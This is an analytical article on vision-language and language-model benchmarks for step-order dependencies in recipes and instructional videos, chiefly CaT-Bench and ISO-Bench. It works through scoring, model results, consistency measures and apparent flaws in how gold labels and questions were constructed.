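# Benchmarks for cross-modal temporal and causal reasoning in vision-language models: what they measure and where they fall short

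## Steps, preconditions and dependency graphs

Benchmarks for cross-modal temporal and causal reasoning test whether an AI system can use pictures and text together to work out which steps of an everyday task must come before others. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with an answer that its makers consider correct (the gold label). A typical question gives the system part of a written recipe and a photograph of another step, such as a cutlet going into beaten egg, and asks whether the photographed step must happen before the written ones. To answer correctly without guessing, the system has to recognise what the cook is doing, find where that step belongs in the recipe and know what must be done before frying.

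The benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder turns each image or video frame into a sequence of vectors, often by cutting it into small square patches and computing one vector per patch. A language model takes the question and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A fusion mechanism connects the two, so that each new token can depend on the visual input as well as the preceding text. The language model also has knowledge about the world, including cooking, from its training on text, so it can answer a question about a recipe correctly without using the picture.

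### Three collections of instructional video

Most of the pictures and clips in these benchmarks come from instructional YouTube videos, in which people film themselves doing tasks such as making a dish or fixing a car. The most important collections are YouCook2, CrossTask and COIN. In all three, annotators marked where each step starts and ends and gave it a short caption.

| | YouCook2 | CrossTask | COIN |
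|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 2,000 | about 4,700 | 11,827 |
| Total length | 176 hours | 376 hours | 476 hours |
| Tasks | 89 recipes | 83, of which 18 have step times | 180, in 12 domains |
| Subjects | cooking | cooking, car maintenance, crafts, home repair | vehicles, gadgets, dishes, sports, housework and others |
| Steps | 7.7 per video | 7.4 per task (the 18 with step times) | 3.9 segments per video |
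| Captions | a new sentence for each step of each video | step labels that all videos of a task share | 778 shared step labels |
| Built for | procedure segmentation | learning to recognise steps from weak supervision | step localization and action segmentation |

Zhou, Xu and Corso (2017), in *Towards Automatic Learning of Procedures from Web Instructional Videos*, built YouCook2 for a task they called procedure segmentation: a program is given an unedited cooking video, without the recipe, and marks where each step begins and ends. One annotator labelled each video and a second checked the labels. The captions are imperative sentences such as "grill the tomatoes in a pan", but the paper's own experiments used only the start and end times. The University of Michigan's *YouCook2 Dataset* page gives an average of 22 videos per recipe, so the dataset shows the same dish made in different ways.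 The paper's use of the word "dependencies" could mislead readers, because it refers to patterns between steps that the program learns in order to predict the next segment, which the paper describes as "which happens after which".

Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues introduced CrossTask in *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos* (2019). They wanted a program to learn what steps look like without anyone marking when the steps happen in the training videos. They had it share what it learned across tasks, so that pouring milk into a latte would help it recognise pouring water into lemonade. The only manual supervision was one ordered list of steps per task, which they took from the how-to website wikiHow and corrected by hand. They added start and end times for the steps in 2,750 videos of 18 tasks, mainly to check the results, and used the other 65 tasks as extra training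 material. CrossTask covers a range of subjects, but 82% of it is cooking, according to *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025).

The closest thing CrossTask has to dependency information is its ordered list of steps for each task, which is a weak substitute. Zhukov and colleagues chose tasks whose step order they considered fixed, and their training method assumes that every video follows the list, an assumption they call "not always strictly correct". On average, 31% of the listed steps do not appear in a video. Even the best possible matching that keeps the listed order misses 14% of the steps. People therefore finish these tasks while departing from the list, and nothing in the data distinguishes harmless departures from those that would spoil the result.

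COIN, the largest and most varied of the three, was designed for step localization, which means finding and naming each step in a video, and for labelling every frame with an action. Six people with experience in the relevant fields wrote the step labels, and three paid workers in turn annotated each video. *COIN* (2019) mentions ordering constraints, such as digging the hole before putting the tree in, but the annotators did not record them. *Comprehensive Instructional Video Analysis* (Tang, Lu and Zhou, 2020), a longer paper on the same collection, compares the annotated steps with a reference order for each task. About 21% of the steps did not follow that order.

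The same paper lists the manual annotations in each of the well-known collections. YouCook2 has step descriptions, time boundaries and object boxes, while CrossTask and COIN have step labels and time boundaries. None of the three records which steps depend on which others, so the teams that later reused the videos had to judge this themselves. Sadana, Lal and Zhou (2025) paired video frames with parts of a plan in *ISO-BENCH*, while Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *VCRBench*, and Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues (2025), in *Can you SPLICE it together?*, asked models to put shuffled clips in order.

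### Observed, usual and required order

A time-stamped video shows the observed order of the steps, which is the order one person happened to do them in. Many videos of the same task show the usual order, which most people follow. The benchmarks test required order, meaning which steps must come before others for the task to succeed. These three orders are easy to confuse because they are often the same.

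When people change a light bulb, the usual order of steps is also the required one. Tang and colleagues counted which step follows which in the COIN training videos, and in 55 of 58 cases people who removed the lampshade took out the old bulb next. The shade has to come off first because it is in the way. But habit alone could produce a similar count. Many cooks chop the vegetables before they heat the pan, though the dish would come out the same in the other order. Frequencies therefore can't show whether an order is required. Even so, *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), a large collection of filmed skilled activities, first drafted its graphs of required order by turning step-to-step transitions that occurred often enough into dependencies.

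Whether steps must follow a particular order depends on their preconditions and effects, two terms from automated planning. A precondition is a state of the world that must hold before someone can carry out a step properly. An effect is a state that the step brings about. Hot oil is a precondition of frying and an effect of heating the oil, so the heating comes first. A later step depends on an earlier one if it needs an effect of the earlier one, directly or through other steps. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a text-only benchmark about recipes, uses a slightly wider definition, under which a later step also depends on an earlier one if it adds to or modifies what the earlier one produced.

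Even the wider definition doesn't fit some cases well. Turning off the stove has to come after frying the cutlets because frying needs the heat, but it uses nothing that frying produces. Whoever writes down the required order still has to include this constraint, or the recipe will allow turning off the stove before the cutlets are done.

In the names and abstracts of these benchmarks, "causal" refers to this relation between steps. For Sadana and colleagues, the effects of one step satisfy the preconditions of another, so the first must occur before the second. This is narrower than causation in the experimental sense, where you show that one thing causes another by changing the first, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the second changes. The gold labels rest on someone's judgement about what a step needs, not on experiments, and Lal and colleagues note that plans in ordinary language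 cannot be run to test whether they are correct. The relation also leaves out much ordinary causal knowledge. For example, hotter oil browns a crust faster, but a question about the order of steps does not test whether a model knows that.

### A six-step recipe

A short recipe, loosely modelled on an example from Sadana and colleagues, makes the difference countable:

1. Heat the oil.
2. Beat the egg.
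3. Coat the cutlets in the egg.
4. Fry the cutlets.
5. Chop the parsley.
6. Garnish the cutlets.

A dependency graph represents each step as a node and each direct dependency as an arrow (an edge) from the earlier step to the later one. This recipe has five edges. Coating needs beaten egg (2→3), frying needs coated cutlets (3→4) and hot oil (1→4), and garnishing needs fried cutlets (4→6) and chopped parsley (5→6). The graph can't contain a cycle, because then some step would have to come before itself. Some researchers draw the arrows the other way, which doesn't change the information in the graph. In *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (Seminara, Farinella and Furnari, 2025), for example, an arrow runs from "Mix" to its precondition, "Crack Egg".

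One step can depend on another without an edge between them. No arrow runs straight from beating the egg (step 2) to frying (step 4), but 2→3→4 is a directed path, a route that follows the arrows. Lal and colleagues treat two steps as dependent if and only if a directed path leads from one to the other. Otherwise, a cook can do them in either order without changing the result.

Six steps form 15 pairs. Nine are dependent: 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 2–6, 3–4, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. The other six are independent: 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–5.

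Without any constraints, the six steps have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orderings. Garnishing has to come last. Among the first four steps, frying comes last and the egg comes before the coating, so the oil can be heated before the egg, between the egg and the coating, or after the coating. The parsley can then go in any of five positions around those four steps, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 valid orderings, about 2% of the total.

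A video of someone making this dish shows one of the 15 valid orders. If the cook follows the list from 1 to 6, the video shows all 15 pairs of steps in a definite order, although the recipe fixes the order of only nine. A second cook who works in the order 5, 2, 3, 1, 4, 6 reverses all six independent pairs. If both dishes turn out well, the two videos together show that none of those six orders is necessary. The remaining nine pairs are harder to settle, because a pair that no video reverses may reflect a real dependency, or it may be that nobody tried it the other way. The images give some further evidence, since a cutlet that goes into the pan with egg on it has already been coated, but the viewer must know from elsewhere whether the coating had to come first.

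The graph also depends on what counts as doing a step properly. A cutlet that starts in cold oil will eventually cook, but it will be greasy. Someone who only asks that the meat be cooked could drop the edge from step 1, heating the oil, to step 4. The gold labels for both of step 1's dependent pairs, 1–4 and 1–6, would then change to independent.

### Scores and what guessing earns

Questions about a pair of steps usually take the form "must this step happen before that one?", with "yes" for dependent pairs and "no" for independent ones. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, hides which kind of mistake a model makes, so benchmark papers tend to report precision and recall for each answer separately. For "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly dependent pairs for which the model answered "yes". F1 combines precision P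 and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so that each class counts equally, however many questions it has.

Suppose a program answers "yes" for all 15 pairs of steps in the cutlet recipe, using only the fact that one step comes earlier in the list. It is right nine times, for an accuracy of 60%. Its precision on "yes" is 9/15 = 0.60 and its recall is 1, which gives a respectable F1 of 0.75. But its F1 for "no" is 0 because it never gives that answer, so its macro F1 is only 0.375.

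Benchmark makers often balance their questions so that half the gold labels are "yes" and half are "no". It is then easy to calculate what different ways of guessing will earn on average:

| Way of answering | F1 for "yes" | F1 for "no" | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 50% |
| "Yes" at random, 80% of the time | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

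Lal and colleagues use a coin flip, 0.50, as their random baseline. A model can score below this and still be no worse than a coin flip at telling dependent pairs from independent ones. A model with a macro F1 of 0.45 may be guessing with a strong lean towards "yes". Recall for each answer will show this lean, as in the table's middle row, where it is 0.80 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no".

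## CaT-Bench: step-order questions about written recipes

In CaT-Bench, presented at a conference in November 2024, Lal and colleagues gave language models only a recipe's title and numbered steps and asked whether one step must happen before or after another. The models they tested are now outdated, but the way they built and scored the questions still matters because later benchmarks adopted it. A team with some of the same members later built the image version, ISO-Bench.

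### From a recipe graph to a question

The labels come from the English Recipe Flow Graph Corpus, which Yamakata, Mori and Carroll published in 2020. It contains 300 recipes from the British and Irish Allrecipes site. The first 100 match the site's mix of dish types, and the other 200 are a random sample, according to Yamakata's *english recipe flowgraph*.

In these graphs, annotators connected individual words, not whole steps. In Yamakata's example, the cook preheats the oven in step 1 and uses it for baking in step 5. One arrow runs from "oven" to "Preheat" in step 1, because the oven is what the cook heats. Another runs from "Preheat" to "oven" in step 5, because this is the oven heated in step 1. If you merge each step's words into one node, the second arrow becomes an edge from step 1 to step 5.

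Lal and colleagues turned each pair of steps into two questions. For beating the egg (step 2) and frying (step 4) in the cutlet recipe, the questions would be "Must Step 2 happen before Step 4?" and "Must Step 4 happen after Step 2?" A directed path leads from step 2 to step 4, so the gold label for both is "yes". No path connects heating the oil with beating the egg, so both questions about that pair get "no". The questions always follow the listed order, so none asks whether a step must happen before one that the recipe lists earlier.

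The main test set has 2,840 questions about 57 recipes. The slides by Lal and colleagues show 710 "before" and 710 "after" questions about dependent pairs of steps, and the same numbers for independent pairs. Independent pairs were more common in the recipes, so the team left some out to balance the set. The paper also mentions a total of 4,260, which appears to include another 1,420 questions with the independent steps swapped. The public version has 9,162 questions about all 300 recipes, according to *Dataset Card for CaT-Bench* by Lal, Cohen and colleagues.

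### Scores of the 2024 models

Lal and colleagues tested nine models, first asking only for "yes" or "no" and then asking for an answer followed by an explanation. The two recall columns below are for the answer-only setting.

| Model | Macro F1, answer only | Macro F1, answer then explanation | Recall for "yes" | Recall for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
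| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

A coin flip earns 0.50, so none of the answer-only scores is good. Showing GPT-4o five solved questions from similar recipes raised its score from 0.49 to 0.68. Taking the majority answer of several samples made no difference. Shortly before publication, the team ran o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 0.80, the best result in the paper, but they did not test it further because each run cost $32. They report no human score on the same questions, so it is hard to know how far 0.80 is from what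 a competent cook would get.

The recall scores show that most models answered "yes" too often. GPT-4o did so for 92% of the dependent pairs but also for 81% of the independent ones, and was right 55% of the time overall. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro leaned toward "no". Asking for explanations reduced the bias without removing it, and o1-preview still did better on dependent pairs (F1 of 0.83) than on independent ones (0.76).

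Lal and colleagues suspect that the models used step order as a shortcut, assuming that an earlier step was probably necessary for a later one. This bias was strongest for steps far apart, where models typically recognised only about 20% of the independent pairs. Independent pairs outnumbered dependent ones before the team balanced the set, so always guessing that one step depends on the other would have done even worse on the full collection.

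### Explaining before or after the answer

Seven of the nine models scored higher when they also had to explain their answers. The explanation came after the "yes" or "no", so the gain has to come from the prompt. The longer prompt asked for an explanation and also for a different output format (JSON, a structured data format, for all but the Gemini models). Lal and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

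They then had GPT-4o explain before answering, the usual form of chain-of-thought prompting. It scored 0.60, better than the 0.49 for an answer alone but worse than the 0.70 it scored when it answered first and then explained. Most of the difference between the two orders came from the independent pairs. When GPT-4o explained first, its recall for "yes" rose to 0.98, but its recall for "no" works out at about 0.32, compared with 0.57 when it answered first. The researchers read the explanations and found that those written first were more often empty, for example stating only that two steps were independent. Some mistook the state of an ingredient, and one about a tomato and lentil soup used an eggplant to justify the answer.

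This is weak evidence that reasoning first hurts. All the longer prompts, including the one with "Think step by step", began by requiring an answer in one sentence, which leaves little room to trace a dependency through five or six steps. The comparison also used only one model. o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, beat every other model tested.

### Two measures of consistency

CaT-Bench measures temporal consistency by asking about the same pair of steps in two equivalent ways, such as whether step 2 must happen before step 4 and whether step 4 must happen after step 2. The score is the share of pairs for which a model gives the same answer to both questions. It was 85% for o1-preview and 80% for GPT-4o without explanations. Gemini 1.5 Flash with explanations scored 43%, below the 50% that coin flips would give.

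These percentages need a baseline, because a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent. GPT-4o, without explanations, said "yes" for 92% of dependent pairs. If it had answered the two versions independently of each other at that rate, they would have matched 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time. For independent pairs, where it said "yes" 81% of the time, the figure is 0.81² + 0.19² = 69%. The average is 77%, and the same calculation works for the other models:

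| Model and setting | Measured consistency | Expected from unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, answer then explanation | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 55% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer then explanation | 80% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 45% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer then explanation | 77% | 72% |

Lal and colleagues were surprised that explanations made most models less consistent. For GPT-4o, at least, the drop from 80% to 67% seems to be a side effect of saying "yes" less often, since its consistency is three or four points above what unrelated answers would give, both with and without explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did become more coherent. Claude's 45% is well below the figure for unrelated answers, which suggests that the choice between "before" and "after" itself pushed its answers in different directions.

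The other measure, order contrastive consistency, uses the swapped questions, in which two independent steps exchange places in the recipe but the question keeps the same step numbers. The correct answer is still "no". The measure is the share of questions for which the model's answer stays the same, and it ranged from 48% for GPT-4o to 84% for Llama 3 8B, both without explanations.

The measure was meant to catch models that rely on the order of the list, but it can't do that by itself. Because the step numbers in the question don't change, the question is still whether the step listed later must come later. A model that says "yes" whenever one step follows another in the list would score 100% on this measure. This may be why Llama 3 8B, one of the worst models at the task, scored as the most consistent.

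Swapping two independent steps can also make the recipe impossible to follow. In the cutlet recipe, heating the oil (step 1) and chopping the parsley (step 5) are independent, but after they are swapped, the cook fries the cutlets before heating the oil. Four of the recipe's six independent pairs produce an impossible order when swapped, and the two that don't are pairs of neighbouring steps. So a model that changes its answer after a swap may be relying on the order of the list, or it may be responding to a recipe that no longer makes sense.

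### What kinds of mistakes GPT-4o made

Lal and colleagues examined 50 explanations that GPT-4o gave for wrong answers. They attributed 40% to multi-hop dependencies, where one step depends on another through steps in between. In one case, GPT-4o said that cooling the shortcakes did not depend on mixing the flour, although the cook has to mix the dough before baking it and bake it before it can cool. Another 20% involved a missed effect and 18% a missed precondition. The rest were about a different step.

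The first three types, which make up 78% of the sample, all describe dependencies that the model missed. But in the score table for this setting, GPT-4o got 14% of the dependent pairs and 43% of the independent pairs wrong, so about three quarters of its mistakes were answering "yes" when the label was "no". Either missed dependencies were unusually common in the sample, or the team used the categories more broadly than their definitions suggest. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that 40% of all GPT-4o's errors came from long chains of steps.

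People also rated the models' explanations for 480 questions, whether or not the answer was right. Explanations from the three stronger models averaged about 3.8 out of 5. The averages fell below 3 when the team set the rating to zero wherever the answer disagreed with the label, so raters had found many explanations convincing even when the answer didn't match the label. The raters agreed well with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were judging the quality of explanations, so their agreement isn't evidence that the dependency labels are right. The accuracy of those labels depends on the people who annotated the graphs.

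### The shortcake example

The paper's main example gives some reason to check the labels. It shows part of a strawberry shortcake recipe and asks whether step 12 must happen after step 7. The gold answer is "no", on the grounds that step 7 belongs to the dough and step 12 to the filling. The middle column below paraphrases the steps printed in the paper.

| Step | As printed | With steps 7 and 13 exchanged |
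|---|---|---|
| 6 | Halve the dough | Halve the dough |
| 7 | Add sugar and beat to stiff peaks | Shape each half into a thick circle |
| 8 | Space out on a baking tray | Space out on a baking tray |
| 9 | Bake | Bake |
| 10 | Cool on a rack | Cool on a rack |
| 11 | Mix butter and lemon zest | Mix butter and lemon zest |
| 12 | Beat the cream until it starts to thicken | Beat the cream until it starts to thicken |
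| 13 | Shape each half into a thick circle | Add sugar and beat to stiff peaks |
| 14 | Split the shortcakes | Split the shortcakes |

Step 7 appears to continue whipping the cream from step 12, because dough does not form stiff peaks and the sugar for the dough already went in with the flour in step 2. The printed order also has the cook shape the dough after baking it. Swapping steps 7 and 13 fixes both problems. Hooper's *Strawberry Lemon Shortcake*, a published recipe with very similar wording, has the corrected order, in which the cook pats the dough into circles before baking and adds the sugar as soon as the cream begins to thicken.

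The figure most likely shows a swapped recipe by mistake. Shaping dough and sweetening cream are independent, so the procedure for making swapped questions could have exchanged these two steps. In that case, the original question was about shaping dough and beating cream, "no" is correct, and only the explanation in the figure is wrong. Alternatively, the dataset may have the steps in the printed order and lack an edge between beating the cream and adding the sugar. Both explanations are inferred from the figure, and only the recipe's entry in the dataset could confirm which is right.

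If the edge really is missing, the label "no" is correct for the original question only by luck, because beating the cream has to come before adding the sugar, not after it. In the swapped version, which the paper also prints, the cream starts to thicken in step 7 and the sugar goes in at step 12. The question is still whether step 12 must happen after step 7, so the right answer is now "yes", but the gold label remains "no". A model that answers both versions correctly would be marked wrong on the swapped one and counted as inconsistent.

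When a recipe's steps are in a workable order, a missing edge makes the label wrong for the original recipe but leaves it correct for the swapped one. If an annotator forgot the edge from heating the oil to frying in the cutlet recipe, "Must Step 4 happen after Step 1?" would be wrongly labeled "no". In the swapped recipe, frying is step 1 and heating the oil is step 4, so "no" is correct. A model that answered both questions correctly would again lose a point and look inconsistent. The omission would also remove the only path from heating the oil to garnishing, so four of the original questions would have wrong labels.

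Another printed example asks whether a cheesecake recipe requires the cook to put a dish of boiling water in the oven after crushing the biscuits. GPT-4o said that it does, because the water should go in just before baking and the biscuit base comes earlier. Raters gave this 5 out of 5, and the paper presents it as a good answer. But the cook could put the water in the oven without having crushed the biscuits. The explanation describes the usual order of work without showing that the order is required.

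### Later scores

No CaT-Bench scores seem to have been published for the large general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. Dey and Lal (2025), in *On the Transferability of Causal Knowledge for Language Models*, trained much smaller models from the T5 and FLAN-T5 families on CaT-Bench questions, which now come with separate training and test files. The weakest reached a macro F1 of 0.80, level with o1-preview, and the strongest reached 0.95. Adding training data about preconditions in news stories raised the weakest model's score to 0.87 but did not help the strongest.

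These small models probably outscored o1-preview because training taught them what the corpus counts as a dependency, not because they understand cooking better. The 2024 models had to infer this from the word "must". The small models may also have picked up surface cues, such as two steps that mention the same ingredient.

The 0.95 score is mildly reassuring about the labels, provided that no recipe appears in both the training and the test questions. A model can't predict random mistakes in a test set, so at most about 5% of the labels can be random mistakes. But if annotators regularly left out a certain kind of edge, a trained model would learn to leave it out too, and its score would go up.

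## ISO-Bench: how images are paired with parts of a plan

In July 2025, Sadana and colleagues released ISO-Bench (Image-State Ordering Benchmark), which adapts CaT-Bench's question about two written steps to an image and a text. A model receives a few steps of a plan and a still from a video of the same task, then answers whether the pictured step must come before or after the written ones.

The ISO-Bench paper gives two accounts of how the questions were made, and they differ on what the answer "no" means. In the main text, "no" means the pictured step and the written steps don't depend on each other. In the appendix, it means the pictured step is one of the written steps. If the appendix is right, a model could get a perfect score without identifying any dependencies.

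### From a video to a question

A YouCook2 video of a cook making chicken parmesan illustrates the procedure. A copy of its annotations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists eight steps with start and end times. The video may not be in ISO-Bench, but it has the same kind of annotations as the videos that are. The captions below are slightly shortened.

| Step | Caption | Time (seconds) | Midpoint |
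|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix bread crumbs and parmesan | 21–32 | 26.5 |
| 2 | Pound the chicken | 36–44 | 40 |
| 3 | Rub on salt and pepper | 44–55 | 49.5 |
| 4 | Flour the chicken, dip it in egg, coat with breadcrumbs | 55–78 | 66.5 |
| 5 | Fry the chicken | 78–96 | 87 |
| 6 | Spread sauce on it | 96–102 | 99 |
| 7 | Top with mozzarella | 102–107 | 104.5 |
| 8 | Bake in the oven | 111–116 | 113.5 |

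Sadana and colleagues saved the frame at the midpoint of each step, so this video would give eight images. They skipped videos with fewer than five steps. For the rest, they picked a random number k from 2 to 4. An "after" question uses the first k steps of the plan as its text, and a "before" question uses the last k.

According to the appendix, they then drew the picture from one of two pools. Pictures for "yes" answers come from the nearest steps outside the text, up to three steps away. Pictures for "no" answers come from the steps in the text. With k = 3, the pools for the chicken video are:

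| Question | Steps in the text | Pictures for "yes" | Pictures for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | 1–3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Before | 6–8 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |

Suppose the frying frame, at 87 seconds, is drawn for the "after" question. An annotator sees the three written steps, the frame and the proposed label in a web app, and clicks "Accept" or "Reject". If the annotator accepts, the item enters the benchmark with the gold label "yes".

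The model gets the frame and a short prompt containing the goal, the three steps under the heading "Plan" and a question about whether the image shows a step that must come after the last one listed. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the plan is incomplete. In one setting the model may only answer "yes" or "no". In the other it reasons first, with a limit of 120 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. Sadana and colleagues excluded responses without a clear "yes" or "no" from the scores.

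The finished benchmark has 764 items from 480 videos:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 187 | 185 | 372 |
| After | 196 | 196 | 392 |
| Total | 383 | 381 | 764 |

Only 139 of the 764 items come from CrossTask (73 "yes" and 66 "no"), and the other 625 come from YouCook2. For the CrossTask items, Sadana and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten videos from each of the 18 tasks with step times. They describe ISO-Bench as spanning cooking, car maintenance, crafting and woodworking, but YouCook2 contains only cooking, and CrossTask is mostly cooking too. If the 139 items have the same mix of topics as all of CrossTask, only about 25 of the 764 items are about anything other than food.

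### What "no" means

In the main text, Sadana and colleagues write that they paired each text with an image from "another step in the same plan". The label records whether there is a causal dependence between the pictured step and any step in the text. In the caption of their statistics table, they also describe the image as showing a step that isn't in the text.

The paper's opening figure gives an example of this kind of "no". The image shows cutlets going into the oven, and the written step is preparing a garnish. The cook can do both at the same time, and to answer correctly, a model has to know that neither step depends on the other. Lal and colleagues use "no" in the same sense in CaT-Bench.

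A "no" item built as the appendix describes is much easier. Suppose the image shows someone pounding chicken and the text gives steps 1 to 3. The question is whether the pictured step must come after step 3, rubbing on salt and pepper. The answer is no, because pounding is step 2. Anyone who recognises the pounding and finds it in the list can answer without knowing why a cook pounds chicken.

When the correct answer is "yes", the picture never shows a step from the text, so a model could answer every question correctly by saying "no" if the pictured step is in the text and "yes" if it isn't. This works for both kinds of question, so the model could ignore the words "before" and "after". It would still need the cross-modal skill of recognising an action in a photograph and matching it to a sentence, but it wouldn't have to reason about what any step requires.

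A model that confuses observed order with required order gets every independent pair in CaT-Bench wrong. If ISO-Bench's appendix is right, the same model would answer every ISO-Bench question correctly, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the picture falls on the stated side (before or after) of the text in the video. But the best of the ten models tested reached a macro F1 of only 0.62 on ISO-Bench, so models don't necessarily use this rule, even though it is easy.

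The text alone shouldn't help a model guess, because Sadana and colleagues chose the written steps in the same way for "yes" and "no" items. A text-only baseline should therefore score about 50%, which is a strength of the design. But the picture alone could help, because the "no" pictures come from the end of the recipe in "before" questions and from the beginning in "after" questions. A model that never saw the written steps could do better than chance by saying "no" to a nearly finished dish in a "before" question and to raw ingredients in an "after" question. The paper includes neither a text-only nor an image-only baseline.

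The other concerns distance. Sadana and colleagues call a question "distant" if the pictured step is at least three steps from the nearest step in the text. A "no" picture shows a step that is in the text, so its distance is zero, while a "yes" picture is one, two or three steps away. Every distant question would therefore have the gold label "yes", and any comparison of close and distant questions would also compare different mixes of "yes" and "no" answers.

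The appendix is probably the more accurate account. It gives the exact positions the frames come from, and in its CrossTask counts, "negative" and "non-dependent" mean the same thing. Each question in the opening figure is about a single numbered step, unlike the questions in the prompt, so the figure looks more like an illustration than a sample of the data. Still, this analysis rests on the paper's documentation, and the released items might differ. An easy check would be to look up the caption of each "no" picture and see whether that step appears in the text.

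### Where the "yes" labels come from

The proposed answer is "yes" because the pictured step and the text occurred in the right order in one video. Sadana and colleagues reason that the pairing should be correct because such frames "genuinely belong before or after the snippet" of text. The frames do belong there in the video, but this doesn't show that the dish requires that order.

Suppose k is 2, so the text has only the first two steps of the chicken recipe, mixing the breadcrumbs and pounding the chicken. The picture shows the next step, rubbing on salt and pepper. The proposed label is "yes", but a cook can season the chicken before pounding it, and seasoning doesn't need the breadcrumbs. The correct response is therefore "Reject", but an annotator who considers whether the order makes sense, rather than whether it is necessary, will probably click "Accept" and add a wrong "yes" to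 the benchmark.

The paper doesn't explain what happened to rejected pairs. The team most likely dropped them, since the paper doesn't mention changing any labels. In that case, the seasoning picture could appear in the benchmark only as a "yes". The same is true of the oven and the garnish, the paper's own example of independent steps. Careful annotators would make the "yes" labels more accurate, but by removing the cases that best distinguish required order from observed order.

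The CrossTask items have the same weakness. Sadana and colleagues don't specify whether these plans follow CrossTask's standard list of steps for each task or the order of steps in each video. The list gives the usual order and a video shows the order someone followed, so either way the judgement that the order is required comes from the annotator.

### Three versions of the question

The paper words the question in three ways:

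- In the main text, the question is whether the pictured step must happen before or after the text as a whole.
- In the definition of the labels, it is whether the pictured step has a causal dependence with any step in the text.
- In the prompt that models receive, it is whether the pictured step must come before the first step of the text, or after the last one.

These can have different correct answers. The table applies them to the six-step cutlet recipe, in which the cook heats the oil, beats the egg, coats the cutlets, fries them, chops the parsley and garnishes. The last column gives the label the procedure in the appendix would propose. "Whole text" means the order is required for every step in the text, which is the most natural reading of the main text.

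| Text | Picture | Question | Whole text | Any step | Prompt | Proposed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop parsley, garnish | Frying | Before | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heat oil, beat egg | Coating | After | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat oil, beat egg, coat, fry | Chopping parsley | After | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fry, chop parsley, garnish | Frying | Before | No | Yes | No | No |

The picture of frying, paired with the steps of chopping parsley and garnishing, shows how this could hurt a good model. Garnishing needs fried cutlets, so an annotator could reasonably accept "yes" because one of the written steps depends on frying. But the prompt asks whether frying must come before the first step in the plan, which is chopping the parsley. The cook can chop the parsley at any time before garnishing, so the correct answer is "no". If the annotator accepted "yes", a model that took the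 prompt literally and answered "no" would be marked wrong.

In the last row, "no" is the right answer to the prompt, since frying can't come before itself, but it is wrong under the definition of the labels, because garnishing depends on frying. So the prompt fits the "no" items well, but the definition fits some of the "yes" items better. In all four rows, the proposed label matches the answer to whether the pictured step came before or after the whole text in the video.

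The explanation of the prompt also doesn't clearly distinguish the usual order of steps from the required order. Sadana and colleagues include the goal so that a model can use knowledge about the dish, for example that Indian curries "usually add tomatoes after onions". This helps a model predict what the cook did next, but not decide whether the cook could have done something else.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed label

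The annotators for CaT-Bench's source recipes connected the actions into graphs, which determined the labels. ISO-Bench's annotators instead reviewed labels that had already been proposed. They were told to accept a "yes" if the frame truly matched the text and a "no" if it truly conflicted with it. An annotator could accept a frame as a match either because the pictured step had to come next or because it plausibly came next.

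Accepting a "yes" is also easier than rejecting one. You can accept it once you see that the order in the video makes sense, but to reject it you have to think of another order and decide that the dish would turn out just as well. Seeing the proposed answer may also bias people toward it. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to be unnecessary orders labeled "yes" than necessary orders labeled "no".

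Readers can't measure how much this matters because Sadana and colleagues don't report how many people labelled the items, how many proposals they rejected or how often two people agreed. It's also unclear whether the annotators were the authors, because the appendix describes the clicking in the first person, while a screenshot caption mentions annotators who received instructions.

The share of rejected "yes" proposals would have been especially useful as a rough estimate of how often the order of steps in a video was unnecessary. It can't be calculated from the CrossTask counts. The 180 starting videos yielded 139 items, but some videos may have been dropped because they had fewer than five steps. Annotators might also have rejected some proposals for reasons unrelated to step order, such as a blurred frame.

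Even a high rate of agreement could arise by chance. If two people each accepted 95% of the proposals at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time.

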